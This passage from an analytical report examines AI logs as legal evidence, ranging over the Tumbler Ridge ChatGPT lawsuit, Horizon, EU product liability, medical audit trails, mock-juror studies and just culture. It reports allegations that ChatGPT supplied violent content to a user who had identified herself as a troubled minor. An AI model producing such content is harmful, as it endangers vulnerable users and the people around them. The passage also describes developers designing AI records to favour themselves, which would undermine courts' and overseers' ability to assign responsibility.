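- OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, but in more than a month nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest.
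- It cited the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the provincial government opposed it.
- It cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but did not show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

Corley allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of practical advice about weapons and explosives. She refused the plaintiffs' own request to hide potential sexual content, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a troubled minor were central to the case. Her ruling matters for accountability because it lets people outside the court, including legislators, journalists and residents of Tumbler Ridge, examine the conversations.

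OpenAI's request to dismiss the lawsuits became public with fewer redactions a few days later. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for the attacker to get violent content. OpenAI answers that she complained about the new model, said she would switch to another company's, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

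To judge how ChatGPT behaved, someone has to go through the complete history and decide which requests were dangerous. A count of refusals or a selection of the worst replies is not enough, because a chatbot that refused 1,800 dangerous requests and answered none is very different from one that refused 1,800 and answered another 500. Both sides therefore need access to the complete history, not just the ability to quote from it.

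The main legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone, as a psychotherapist may have when a patient threatens a particular person. OpenAI denies that it did. The full chat history can help to show what OpenAI could have known and when, but it would not settle whether that knowledge created a duty, which is a question of law. The reasons for not calling the police would be in the staff's messages and memories.

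Lawsuits also give companies a reason to write less down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that AI companies create the most evidence that they foresaw a harm when they warn most honestly about risks. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour, but note that the same warnings could help a company show that it took safety seriously. This pressure is likely to affect activity logs less, because a company needs them to run and repair its systems, than records of why it accepted a risk, which it can easily stop keeping. In the sepsis case, the hospital might keep every score but stop writing down why it chose 25%.

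### The cost to users

Records that help people sue a company can also expose its users. In a Washington Post review, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants do not have to present all the evidence they collect. In most of the cases the review describes in detail, someone used the logs against the person who had written to the chatbot.

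A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction, and the companies' lawyers responded with his private conversations with ChatGPT, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a settlement. In Missouri, a student let police search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had damaged cars in a car park. He later pleaded guilty. In Michigan, a salesman sued by his former employer had asked whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email, and the judge treated his conduct as compelling evidence that he had intentionally withheld information.

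Some disclosures protect people. OpenAI reported a Florida user who had described plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty after his arrest. The logs supported the police case that his threats were credible. But a company cannot record only the conversations that later turn out to matter.

Lawsuits between companies can expose the conversations of people with no connection to the dispute. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) describes a copyright case brought by newspapers, in which a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations despite its privacy policies. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)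 reports that she saw no demonstrated risk to privacy, given the removal of those details and an order restricting how the newspapers could use the data.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers. American courts do not currently do so. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York let prosecutors use a financial executive's conversations with Claude about his possible defence, because Claude is not a lawyer and his lawyers had not told him to consult it. If users held such a privilege, as lawyers' clients do, Raine's parents could probably waive it on their son's behalf. But the families in Tumbler Ridge might be unable to see the logs, because the privilege would belong to the attacker or her estate. The privilege could therefore also shield a company from claims by people its users harm.

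### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Even when courts can obtain a computer record, they can trust it too much, as the Post Office scandal in Britain shows. The scandal involved Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 for the subpostmasters who ran its local branches, and the technology company Fujitsu maintained it. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office had brought most of the prosecutions itself.

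English law made these records hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it was impractical. Courts then applied to computers an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

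The presumption can work well for a device that people can test easily. It worked badly for Horizon, because a subpostmaster could see the shortfall but not the fault that caused it. The best evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's records of known errors and its detailed transaction data, which the defence needed the prosecution's help to get. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon might have caused her shortfall, and her lawyers repeatedly sought more information about its problems. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

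More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An entry under a subpostmaster's name therefore did not prove what the subpostmaster had done. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

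It is debatable how much of this was due to the presumption. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose them to defendants. Full disclosure would have given many subpostmasters the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption. But the presumption made it easier to prosecute without looking for faults, since a prosecutor could rely on Horizon's figures until someone produced evidence against them.

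The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. The main difficulty was how to avoid requiring an expert witness for every text message or breath test, and the ministry proposed to focus on evidence that software generates rather than material that a device merely records. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the presumption stayed in force while the ministry considered the responses. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall and colleagues, 2021), by a group of lawyers and computer scientists, had already proposed that a party relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known errors, security standards and history of changes, and should have to prove reliability in more detail only if this material raised doubts.

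Horizon is a reason for caution about AI logs, though not direct evidence that they are unreliable. Its records were automatic, time-stamped and linked to named users, yet they still implicated innocent people. With AI systems, the presumption that a computer was working correctly may also be irrelevant to the real dispute. The sepsis tool could calculate its score of 20% exactly as its developers intended and still seriously underestimate the risk for patients after surgery.

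### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has taken nearly the opposite approach for defective products. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for certain harms that defective products cause, even without fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update can make one count as a new product.

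In many European countries, litigants have far less power to demand documents from each other than they do in the United States. Article 9 of the directive changes this for product claims. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a log consists of millions of lines of code and numbers.

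The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 tells courts to presume some of these in certain situations:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
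- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. They still put pressure on the party with the best access to the evidence, whereas the English presumption favours whoever relies on the computer. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs had not shown bad faith or serious damage to their case, so Bloom refused to treat Autopilot as defective. Article 10 contains neither condition. A European court could therefore presume a defect when a manufacturer fails to hand over data it has, even through a careless search, but someone would still have to discover that the manufacturer had the data.

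The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to build logging into their products. Under its preamble, a product can break mandatory safety rules if it lacks a legally required means of recording its operation. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, a vendor whose high-risk system cannot record its operation may therefore face a presumption that the system is defective.

These rules solve much of the problem of one-sided access for people physically injured by a product. They help less when the log no longer exists, because a manufacturer that lawfully deleted it before the claim may escape the presumption for failing to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the other presumptions. Obtaining disclosure can also be difficult, since an injured person may need some technical evidence to make a claim plausible enough to get the rest.

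The rules mainly cover manufacturers and other suppliers, not the organisations that use the product. If the patient had died in a European hospital, his family could use the directive to seek the vendor's test results. The directive would not give them a claim against the hospital for choosing a 25% threshold or telling nurses to rely on the alerts. Access to the hospital's records would depend on national medical and procedural law.

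The directive covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected for a job or loan could not use it to obtain the log. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

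## AI records in medical malpractice cases

The family's claim against the hospital itself would be for medical malpractice, which is negligence by a health professional or institution. Patient-record software already logs what staff do with the records, and American lawyers have used those logs in malpractice cases for years. Their experience is a good test of whether injured people can obtain and rely on automatic records.

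A malpractice claimant must prove the elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is seldom in doubt once a clinician has taken charge of a patient. To prove breach, the claimant must show that the care fell below what competent members of the profession ordinarily provide in such circumstances, which usually requires testimony from an expert in the same field. In the sepsis case, an experienced nurse might testify about how closely nurses usually watch surgical patients who have triggered no alert. The tool's log could show what information reached this nurse and when, but not what other nurses do.

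### The audit trail behind the chart

An electronic health record keeps an audit trail of who opened a patient's chart, when and from where, and what they did in it. Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* that the trail covers viewing and printing as well as editing, and that ordinary users do not see it. A lawyer can use it to find out how soon a doctor read an urgent note, or whether the doctor wrote a progress note at the time stamped on it. The American Academy of Family Physicians warns its members that lawyers also look for notes that a doctor entered before the visit.

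Hospitals do not usually include the audit trail when they hand over a chart, so the patient's lawyer has to know to ask for it. American courts have often ordered hospitals to produce it. In *Vargas v. Lee*, a patient developed gangrene after foot surgery at a New York hospital in 2012 and needed an amputation. The court ordered the hospital, over its objection, to produce the trail for the period just after the operation. The patient won, although Tewfik and colleagues could not tell how much the trail had contributed. In *Miller v. Sauberman*, the chart contained conflicting same-day entries about whether the patient had pressure ulcers. The hospital, which had an outdated system and needed outside help to extract the data, estimated the cost at $250,000. The judge still ordered the hospital to produce the trail, to establish whether anyone had altered the record.

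A court order does not guarantee a complete log. ARBD's *Audit Trail Use in Medical Negligence Cases* includes a plaintiffs' law firm's account of a medical practice that said only one version of a chart existed but eventually produced three. The practice's first audit log lacked some entries. The firm kept asking, and the missing entries showed that the practice's chief operating officer had accessed the record while the doctor was editing it.

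*How to Limit Liability Risk Through Thoughtful Interaction With EHR*, from the malpractice insurer Curi, describes a case in which the audit trail helped a patient. The patient had visited an emergency department four times before receiving a new diagnosis. The trail showed that the first doctor had then added the diagnosis to her original note without marking it as a late entry. The jury concluded that she was protecting herself and found for the patient. Curi thinks the doctors might otherwise have persuaded the jury that the diagnosis had been improbable at that stage. The alteration may therefore have decided the case, although it did not show whether the doctor's original judgement was careless.

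An audit trail can also clear a clinician. A patient accused an emergency doctor of never telling him that an X-ray showed a mass that needed follow-up. In *Hard to dispute evidence shows EPs were not negligent*, a claims specialist reports that the record's metadata proved staff had contacted the patient and told him the results. Without the metadata, the case might have depended on whether the patient's or the doctor's memory was more credible.

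Audit trails are better evidence of simple facts, such as whether someone changed an entry or made contact, than of what people knew. *Electronic fingerprints are making some malpractice claims indefensible* describes a patient who inhaled fluid or food during a procedure and suffered brain or nerve damage. The dispute concerned when the doctor had learned of a radiology report. The log showed when a nurse had opened the radiology software, but not whether she then read the report and told the doctor. The presumption that she did was enough for the case to settle.

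The timing of an entry can also support opposite conclusions. If a doctor writes a note hours after an emergency, the defence can argue that the doctor was busy with the patient, and the patient's lawyer can argue that the doctor was working out what to write. Tewfik and colleagues add that record systems differ in how much they log and that studies have found inaccuracies in the logs.

Automatic records can still be a clear improvement on what they replace. Anaesthetists used to chart a patient's blood pressure and heart rate by hand, and often drew suspiciously smooth lines that colleagues called "train tracks". When monitors began recording the readings directly, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation worried that lawyers would blame any bad result on normal fluctuations, but it also expected an unbiased record to help refute false claims. Tewfik and colleagues say it is still unclear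 whether electronic records have increased or reduced anaesthetists' liability overall.

### How a logged AI finding changes the verdict

Courts have decided few cases about harm from medical AI. Stanford HAI (2024) reviewed 803 court cases for a policy brief and found 51 decisions worth close study, which covered physical injuries from software of all kinds, inside and outside medicine. Researchers have therefore run studies with mock jurors.

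Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a radiologist who missed signs of cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly varied what people were told about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

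| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it calls clear | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same error in every scenario, but the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the brain bleed than when no AI was involved. When the AI also missed the bleed, blame did not fall significantly unless participants learned how rarely the AI missed one. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

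The error rates had less effect in the cancer case. Disclosing them reduced blame by 5.6 points when the AI had flagged the cancer and by 7.1 points when it had not. If the five subgroups were equal in size, each had about 136 people, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The flag itself increased blame by 13.5 points, which is too large a difference to dismiss as chance.

Jurors may be reasonable to blame a radiologist more for dismissing an AI's flag. Unlike the outcome, which biases judgements in hindsight, the flag was available when the radiologist made the decision and was a reason to look again. The effect of telling jurors the AI's error rate is harder to defend. If half of the AI's flags are false alarms, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of bleeding, which is a strong reason for a second look before anyone gives the patient a drug that makes bleeding worse.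 Yet participants who learned this rate were about as lenient as those who had heard of no AI. They may have overcorrected for trusting the flag too much.

The log entry for one scan does not contain the share of the AI's flags that are false alarms. Someone has to calculate that rate from many scans, and it varies between hospitals. Suppose an AI flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 10% of scans without one. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have a bleed, the AI raises 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so half are false alarms. In a hospital where only 10 in 1,000 have a bleed, it raises 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so 92% are false alarms. A vendor's published rate could therefore badly mislead a jury about the flag the radiologist dismissed.

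Jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of dismissed AI flags. A radiologist who dismisses a false alarm spares the patient needless tests, and nobody sues, so the cases that reach court are those in which the AI was right. To judge whether a radiologist dismisses flags too readily, a jury would need the log of all the flags the radiologist dismissed, along with those patients' outcomes.

Whether the radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. In a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, the same research group gave 282 people the brain bleed case, and the AI correctly flagged the scan in every version. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again with it, and found no bleeding either time. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI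 workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty after the single read, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read.

Jurors blamed the radiologist less in the double-read version, even though the radiologist made the mistake twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the suggestion that jurors reward a deliberate process, and that a single read may look like passive deference to the AI. The point about deference fits poorly, because the radiologist in the single-read version contradicted the AI. Jurors may instead see the first reading as evidence that the radiologist did the job properly. If so, a hospital would need time stamps to prove that the first reading came before the AI's result, and its audit trail could provide them.

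In both studies, people read a short written case and answered one question about breach, without having to decide on causation or damages. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the newer study cannot predict real verdicts and did not test double reads in which the AI misses the abnormality. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, so the effect would probably appear mainly in the settlements lawyers advise their clients to accept.

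Radiologists may defer to AI anyway. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are now so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to, and that this leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that an AI's mistake can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. A log of disagreements can therefore make it easier to assign blame while making some diagnoses worse.

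### Chan's model of the usable record

The mock-juror studies test how people react to a given record. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan asks which liability rule suits which record. Chan models an AI that acts as a doctor, rather than as a tool that a doctor consults. The model centres on the "legally usable medical record", meaning the inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions, follow-up instructions and outcomes that can be used to assign responsibility in courts, insurance, regulation and contracts.

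Suppose, for example, that an AI prescribes tablets for an infection, and the patient gets much worse and suffers a $100,000 loss. The AI may have chosen the wrong drug, the patient may have stopped taking the tablets, or the infection may have resisted the correct treatment.

1. Suppose the record is detailed enough to tell these causes apart. A court can then make the developer pay the full $100,000 when the AI chose the wrong drug, and nothing otherwise. The developer has a reason to prevent every error that costs less to prevent than the harm it would cause. Patients who stop their treatment early bear the loss themselves, so they have a reason to continue.
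2. Suppose the record contains only the prescription and the outcome. The court can then only attach a payment to the bad outcome, whatever its cause. To give the developer the full incentive, the payment has to be $100,000. To give the patient the full incentive, it has to be zero. Any amount in between weakens both.

Chan finds that strong liability for the AI's faults achieves the standard ideal of accident law when courts have the detailed record. The ideal may be impossible to achieve with the coarse record, because the payment that penalizes the AI's faults "also insures the patient's hidden action". This problem is probably smaller for serious harms than the example suggests, since few people would risk a dangerous infection for the chance of compensation. It matters more for minor harms and for instructions that patients find burdensome.

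Sometimes the wrong drug and the missed tablets both contribute to the harm. Chan argues that liability should then depend on a score for marginal responsibility rather than a label for the most probable cause. In ordinary economic usage, marginal responsibility means how much difference a change in conduct would have made. Benchmarks in which investigators must name a single culprit produce the kind of label that Chan considers unsuitable.

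In Chan's model, the best rule depends on the record and may be strict liability, negligence, shared fault, a safe harbour for developers who meet set conditions, a continuous warranty, or no liability at all. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, by Mao, Huang and Shen, studies a different situation, in which a human doctor decides whether to follow an imperfect AI. It finds that when nobody else can observe how skilled doctors are, the best scheme sets the same level of liability for all of them. A court could apply this scheme without a record of each doctor's skill, but the scheme does not cover cases in which no doctor was involved.

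Chan also describes algorithmic defensive design, in which developers can shape both the AI's advice and the record on which their liability depends. It is a counterpart to defensive medicine, in which doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order unnecessary tests. For example, an AI doctor could end every consultation with a warning to seek help if symptoms persist, log in detail whether the patient did so, and keep no record of the other diagnoses it considered. Every entry would be true, but the log would favour the developer in most disputes. A regulator could counter this by specifying what the record must contain.

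Although the sepsis tool only advised the nurse, its log is a coarse record in Chan's sense. However many scores the log contains, no one can use it to separate the effect of the delay from the normal course of the disease.

### Records kept outside the chart

An audit trail shows what staff did in the health record. The vendor often holds the information that explains an AI tool's output, such as the model version and its test results. If the hospital doesn't have this information, the patient's lawyer has to demand it from the vendor separately. Stanford HAI reports that Mello advises hospitals to document exactly which model version and software package they use. A hospital that does this can at least tell the court which version to ask for.

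According to Tewfik and colleagues, agreements for health record software often shift responsibility for injuries to the buyer, whatever the cause. If contracts for AI tools do the same, the vendor, which has the best evidence about the tool, may have little money at stake in a malpractice case. Mello thinks hospitals can resist such terms because many vendors are eager to sell, often in exchange for patient data, and recommends that hospitals negotiate for developers to bear a fair share of the liability.

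Hospitals also have to decide which AI records to keep and where. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm that advises health systems, recommend limiting what goes into the patient's chart. One of them, Alaap Shah, would put clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, handle drafts and advisory outputs under a retention policy, and keep system logs and confidence scores in separate technical files. His colleague Jim Flynn asks whether an output materially informed or documented a clinical decision, and warns that keeping too much also creates litigation risk.

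Separate files make medical sense because a doctor who opens a chart in an emergency should not have to search through thousands of scores. But under Shah's scheme, a family that asked for the patient's medical record might never learn about the sepsis tool's 20% score, because the score would be in a technical file.

*Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. Mock jurors' responses suggest that such a record would hurt the hospital's defense when the AI had flagged something the radiologist missed. It could help when the AI had missed it too, provided the jury also learned how rarely the AI misses anything. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason to delete the first kind of record and keep the second. The best protection against selective deletion is a retention rule set before anyone knows which patients will be harmed.

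A third obstacle is peer-review privilege. When a patient dies unexpectedly, a hospital often asks a group of clinicians to review the care. Nearly every American state has a law that lets the hospital withhold at least some of the review records from people who sue it. In an influential early case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a claimant see the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death. It reasoned that doctors would not criticise each other's work honestly if their comments could become evidence. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 added protection for analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations.

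These privileges generally do not cover the original records. A hospital cannot make the sepsis tool's log secret by giving it to a review group, so the family should still be able to obtain the patient's scores. But the privileges may cover the group's analysis of the log, even when it is the most important evidence of what the hospital knew. For example, a quality committee might have reviewed hundreds of cases a year before the death and concluded that the tool often missed sepsis after surgery. The family could try to repeat that analysis, but would need the records of many other patients, which privacy law protects.

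Without the privilege, hospitals that fear lawsuits may stop looking for defects in their tools. Florida voters nevertheless amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court held that the federal act did not override this right. In most other states, how much a family can learn about a tool's known defects may depend on whether a privileged committee or ordinary management investigated them.

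### AI scribes that write errors into the chart

Audit trails are useful partly because courts give the chart great weight. Tewfik and colleagues describe it as the most compelling evidence in a malpractice dispute, ahead of what people later remember. Software has sometimes made the chart less reliable. In one claim from *Electronic fingerprints*, a doctor's software filled in normal findings unless he changed them, and he usually pressed enter to save time. His office record therefore described a patient with a replaced heart valve as normal, although he had noted the valve in the hospital's record.

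AI scribes increase this risk because they write the whole note. A scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a summary for the chart. Ontario's government approved 20 vendors whose scribes health workers could buy, after a selection process run by its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario. The agency had given every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) went through their comments and found errors in the notes from all 20:

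- Nine scribes invented information, such as a blood test or a referral for therapy. Invented statements included that there were "no masses found" and that the patient was anxious.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These numbers count vendors, so they do not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often each scribe makes mistakes, but serious mistakes were common enough that most of the products made one in this very short test. Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. *If AI scribes were the test run*, a Healthy Debate article by doctors who all use scribes, says the audit's most significant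 finding was how heavily Supply Ontario had relied on what vendors reported about themselves.

The purchasing agency knew about the errors when it approved the vendors. Its scoring gave the accuracy of the notes 20 of 530 points, or 4%, and a presence in Ontario 30%. It set no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still reached the 371 points needed for approval. Evidence of why an unreliable AI scribe was used in a consultation may therefore be in the agency's score sheets rather than in any log of the consultation.

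According to CP24 (2026), the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors occurred in testing and that doctors make the final decisions on matters such as prescriptions. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, likewise considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk if purchasing is disciplined and people review the notes. A doctor who has just seen the patient may well notice a wrong drug, but another doctor who opens the chart months later did not hear the conversation and has no reason to doubt an entry that no masses were found.

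An invented finding could also defeat a justified malpractice claim. If the patient later turns out to have a tumour, the entry would suggest that the doctor had looked for masses. A wrong drug name could make a careful doctor appear negligent. The audit trail would not expose either error, because it would correctly show that the doctor had saved the note and that nobody had altered it since.

A recording of the visit could settle what the doctor and patient said. A clinic that deletes recordings and drafts soon afterward, to protect privacy or reduce its legal risk, loses the only independent check on the note. If the chart lists the wrong drug, nobody could tell from the records whether the doctor misspoke or the AI scribe transcribed the words incorrectly.

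Ontario told doctors in its guidelines to check the AI scribe's notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended making confirmation compulsory. Supply Ontario agreed to explore with vendors whether this was feasible for future purchases, and to set minimum scores in its technical evaluation, but refused to give accuracy more weight. Compulsory confirmation would add a log entry with the doctor's name beside the scribe's mistakes, but the entry would not show whether the doctor had enough time to find them.

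## Assigning blame fairly: just culture and the human who signed off

If a log names the doctor who approved an AI scribe's mistake, an investigator knows whom to question. The first half of the fifth premise is that a clearer record also leads to fairer consequences for people like that doctor. That claim is wrong if the record mainly makes it easier to punish the last person who used the system.

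Hospitals that want to assign blame fairly often adopt a just culture, an approach that responds to honest errors by supporting staff and fixing the system, and reserves punishment for reckless or deliberate conduct. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) reports that the most common definition holds organisations accountable for the systems they design and employees accountable for the choices they make within them. A decision log contains much more about employees' choices than about the design of the system.

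### Three explanations for one dismissed alert

In the original sepsis case, the tool sent no alert. Suppose instead that the score reached 27% at 02:00, the tool alerted the nurse, the nurse dismissed the alert nine seconds later, and the patient died. The log would contain the score, the times, the nurse's identifier and the dismissal.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who popularised just culture in American hospitals, sorts conduct into three categories. Human error is an unintended slip. At-risk behaviour is a choice whose risk the person does not recognise, or wrongly believes to be justified. Reckless behaviour means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

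| Category | What the nurse might have done | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Meant to open the alert and pressed the wrong button | Console the nurse and redesign the screen |
| At-risk behaviour | Dismissed the alert unread because nearly all the others that week had been false | Coach the nurse and reduce the false alarms |
| Reckless behaviour | Knew the patient was getting worse and dismissed the alert to avoid the work | Discipline the nurse |

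All three explanations would leave the same log entry. Nine seconds is too short to examine a patient, but the nurse might have just come from the bedside. To choose among them, an investigator needs to know what the nurse noticed and believed.

The investigator also needs to know about the nurse's working conditions. Staff rotas show how many patients the nurse had, and training records may show what the hospital had taught nurses about the alerts. The patient's entry doesn't include this information or the number of false alarms that night, although someone could work out that number from other patients' entries and outcomes. At the false-alarm rate in the Boston study of the Epic model, a nurse who received 25 alerts in a shift could expect only one to be true. If each proper check took ten minutes, checking all 25 would take more than four hours and might mean neglecting other patients.

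Marx's categories disregard the outcome, so nurses who dismissed the same alert for the same reason should get the same response whether the patient died or recovered. Paradiso writes that healthcare organisations most often base their response on how much harm occurred. A log could help a hospital avoid this, because it also contains the dismissed alerts that led to no harm. The hospital could regularly review a sample of these and coach nurses before anyone died.

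Many organisations turn the categories into a decision tree, whose questions lead an investigator to a verdict. Paradiso recommends such tools because they can make investigations more consistent and reduce outcome bias. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, object that the tools can imply that an action is simply acceptable or unacceptable, without enough regard for the messy system around it. Logs could make this problem worse, because an investigator can check in a minute from the time stamps whether a nurse followed the procedure, but may need days of interviews to find out whether anyone could have followed it that night.

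### The substitution test for a nurse and for a model

The psychologist James Reason recommends a substitution test in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The investigator imagines replacing the nurse with a colleague of similar training and experience who knows only what the nurse knew at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same, blaming the nurse is inappropriate, and the investigator should look for the cause in the nurse's working conditions.

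Investigators often apply the test by asking colleagues what they would have done. But the colleagues usually know the patient died, and may overestimate how careful they would have been. The log allows a better test because it shows how other nurses responded to similar alerts before the death. If they dismissed 180 of 200 such alerts within ten seconds, the nurse did what was normal on that ward, but if they dismissed only 20, the nurse's choice needs more explanation. This is one of the clearest ways logs could make blame fairer, but the investigator has to look beyond the entry for the patient who died.

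The test can excuse a dangerous habit if everyone shares it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not providing working radios, even though few owners provided them. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The 180 dismissals would similarly count in the nurse's favor and against the hospital, which had let its staff get used to ignoring the tool.

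An investigator can run a version of the test on a model instead of imagining the result. Rerunning the sepsis tool would only reproduce its score, which is not evidence of fault or its absence. Rerunning a language model several times is more informative. For example, Anthropic's reruns showed that one model's decision to stop had been unusual.

Rerunning a model shows how the same system tends to behave, whereas Reason's test substitutes a comparable colleague. A consistent result therefore has almost the opposite meaning. If every comparable nurse would have dismissed the alert, that is a reason to excuse the nurse, but a harmful action that recurs in 90% of a model's reruns is evidence of a defect that its developer should have found. If the model takes that action once in 10,000 runs, a developer who ran 1,000 tests would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

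Another vendor's tool would be a closer equivalent of the colleague. If several comparable tools, set to the same false-alarm rate, would have alerted the nurse to a patient this one missed, the vendor should explain why. In each case the test helps judge the people who built or chose the system, not the model.

### A restorative alternative

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, thinks that approaches like Marx's remain too close to punishment. In his book *Just Culture*, he describes a restorative approach in which people ask who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need, rather than which rule someone broke and what that person deserves.

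After the dismissed alert, the patient's family may need a truthful account, an apology, money and evidence that the hospital has changed something. The nurse may need help too. Paradiso cites an estimate that half of clinicians become "second victims", who struggle emotionally after an error or a patient's injury. The other nurses need to know whether they can rely on the tool.

The log helps here mainly by giving the family a reliable timeline within days. It cannot show what the family wants, or who owes them an explanation for the false alarms that had led nurses to ignore the tool. A restorative process also depends on who runs it. If the hospital invites the nurse to apologise but never asks the vendor or its own committee to attend, the family gets an apology from the person with the least influence over the tool. Dekker's questions also do not provide a judgement of what happened,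 and some families will want one from an independent body.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. When something goes wrong, people hold the nearest operator responsible, even if the operator had little control over what the system did.

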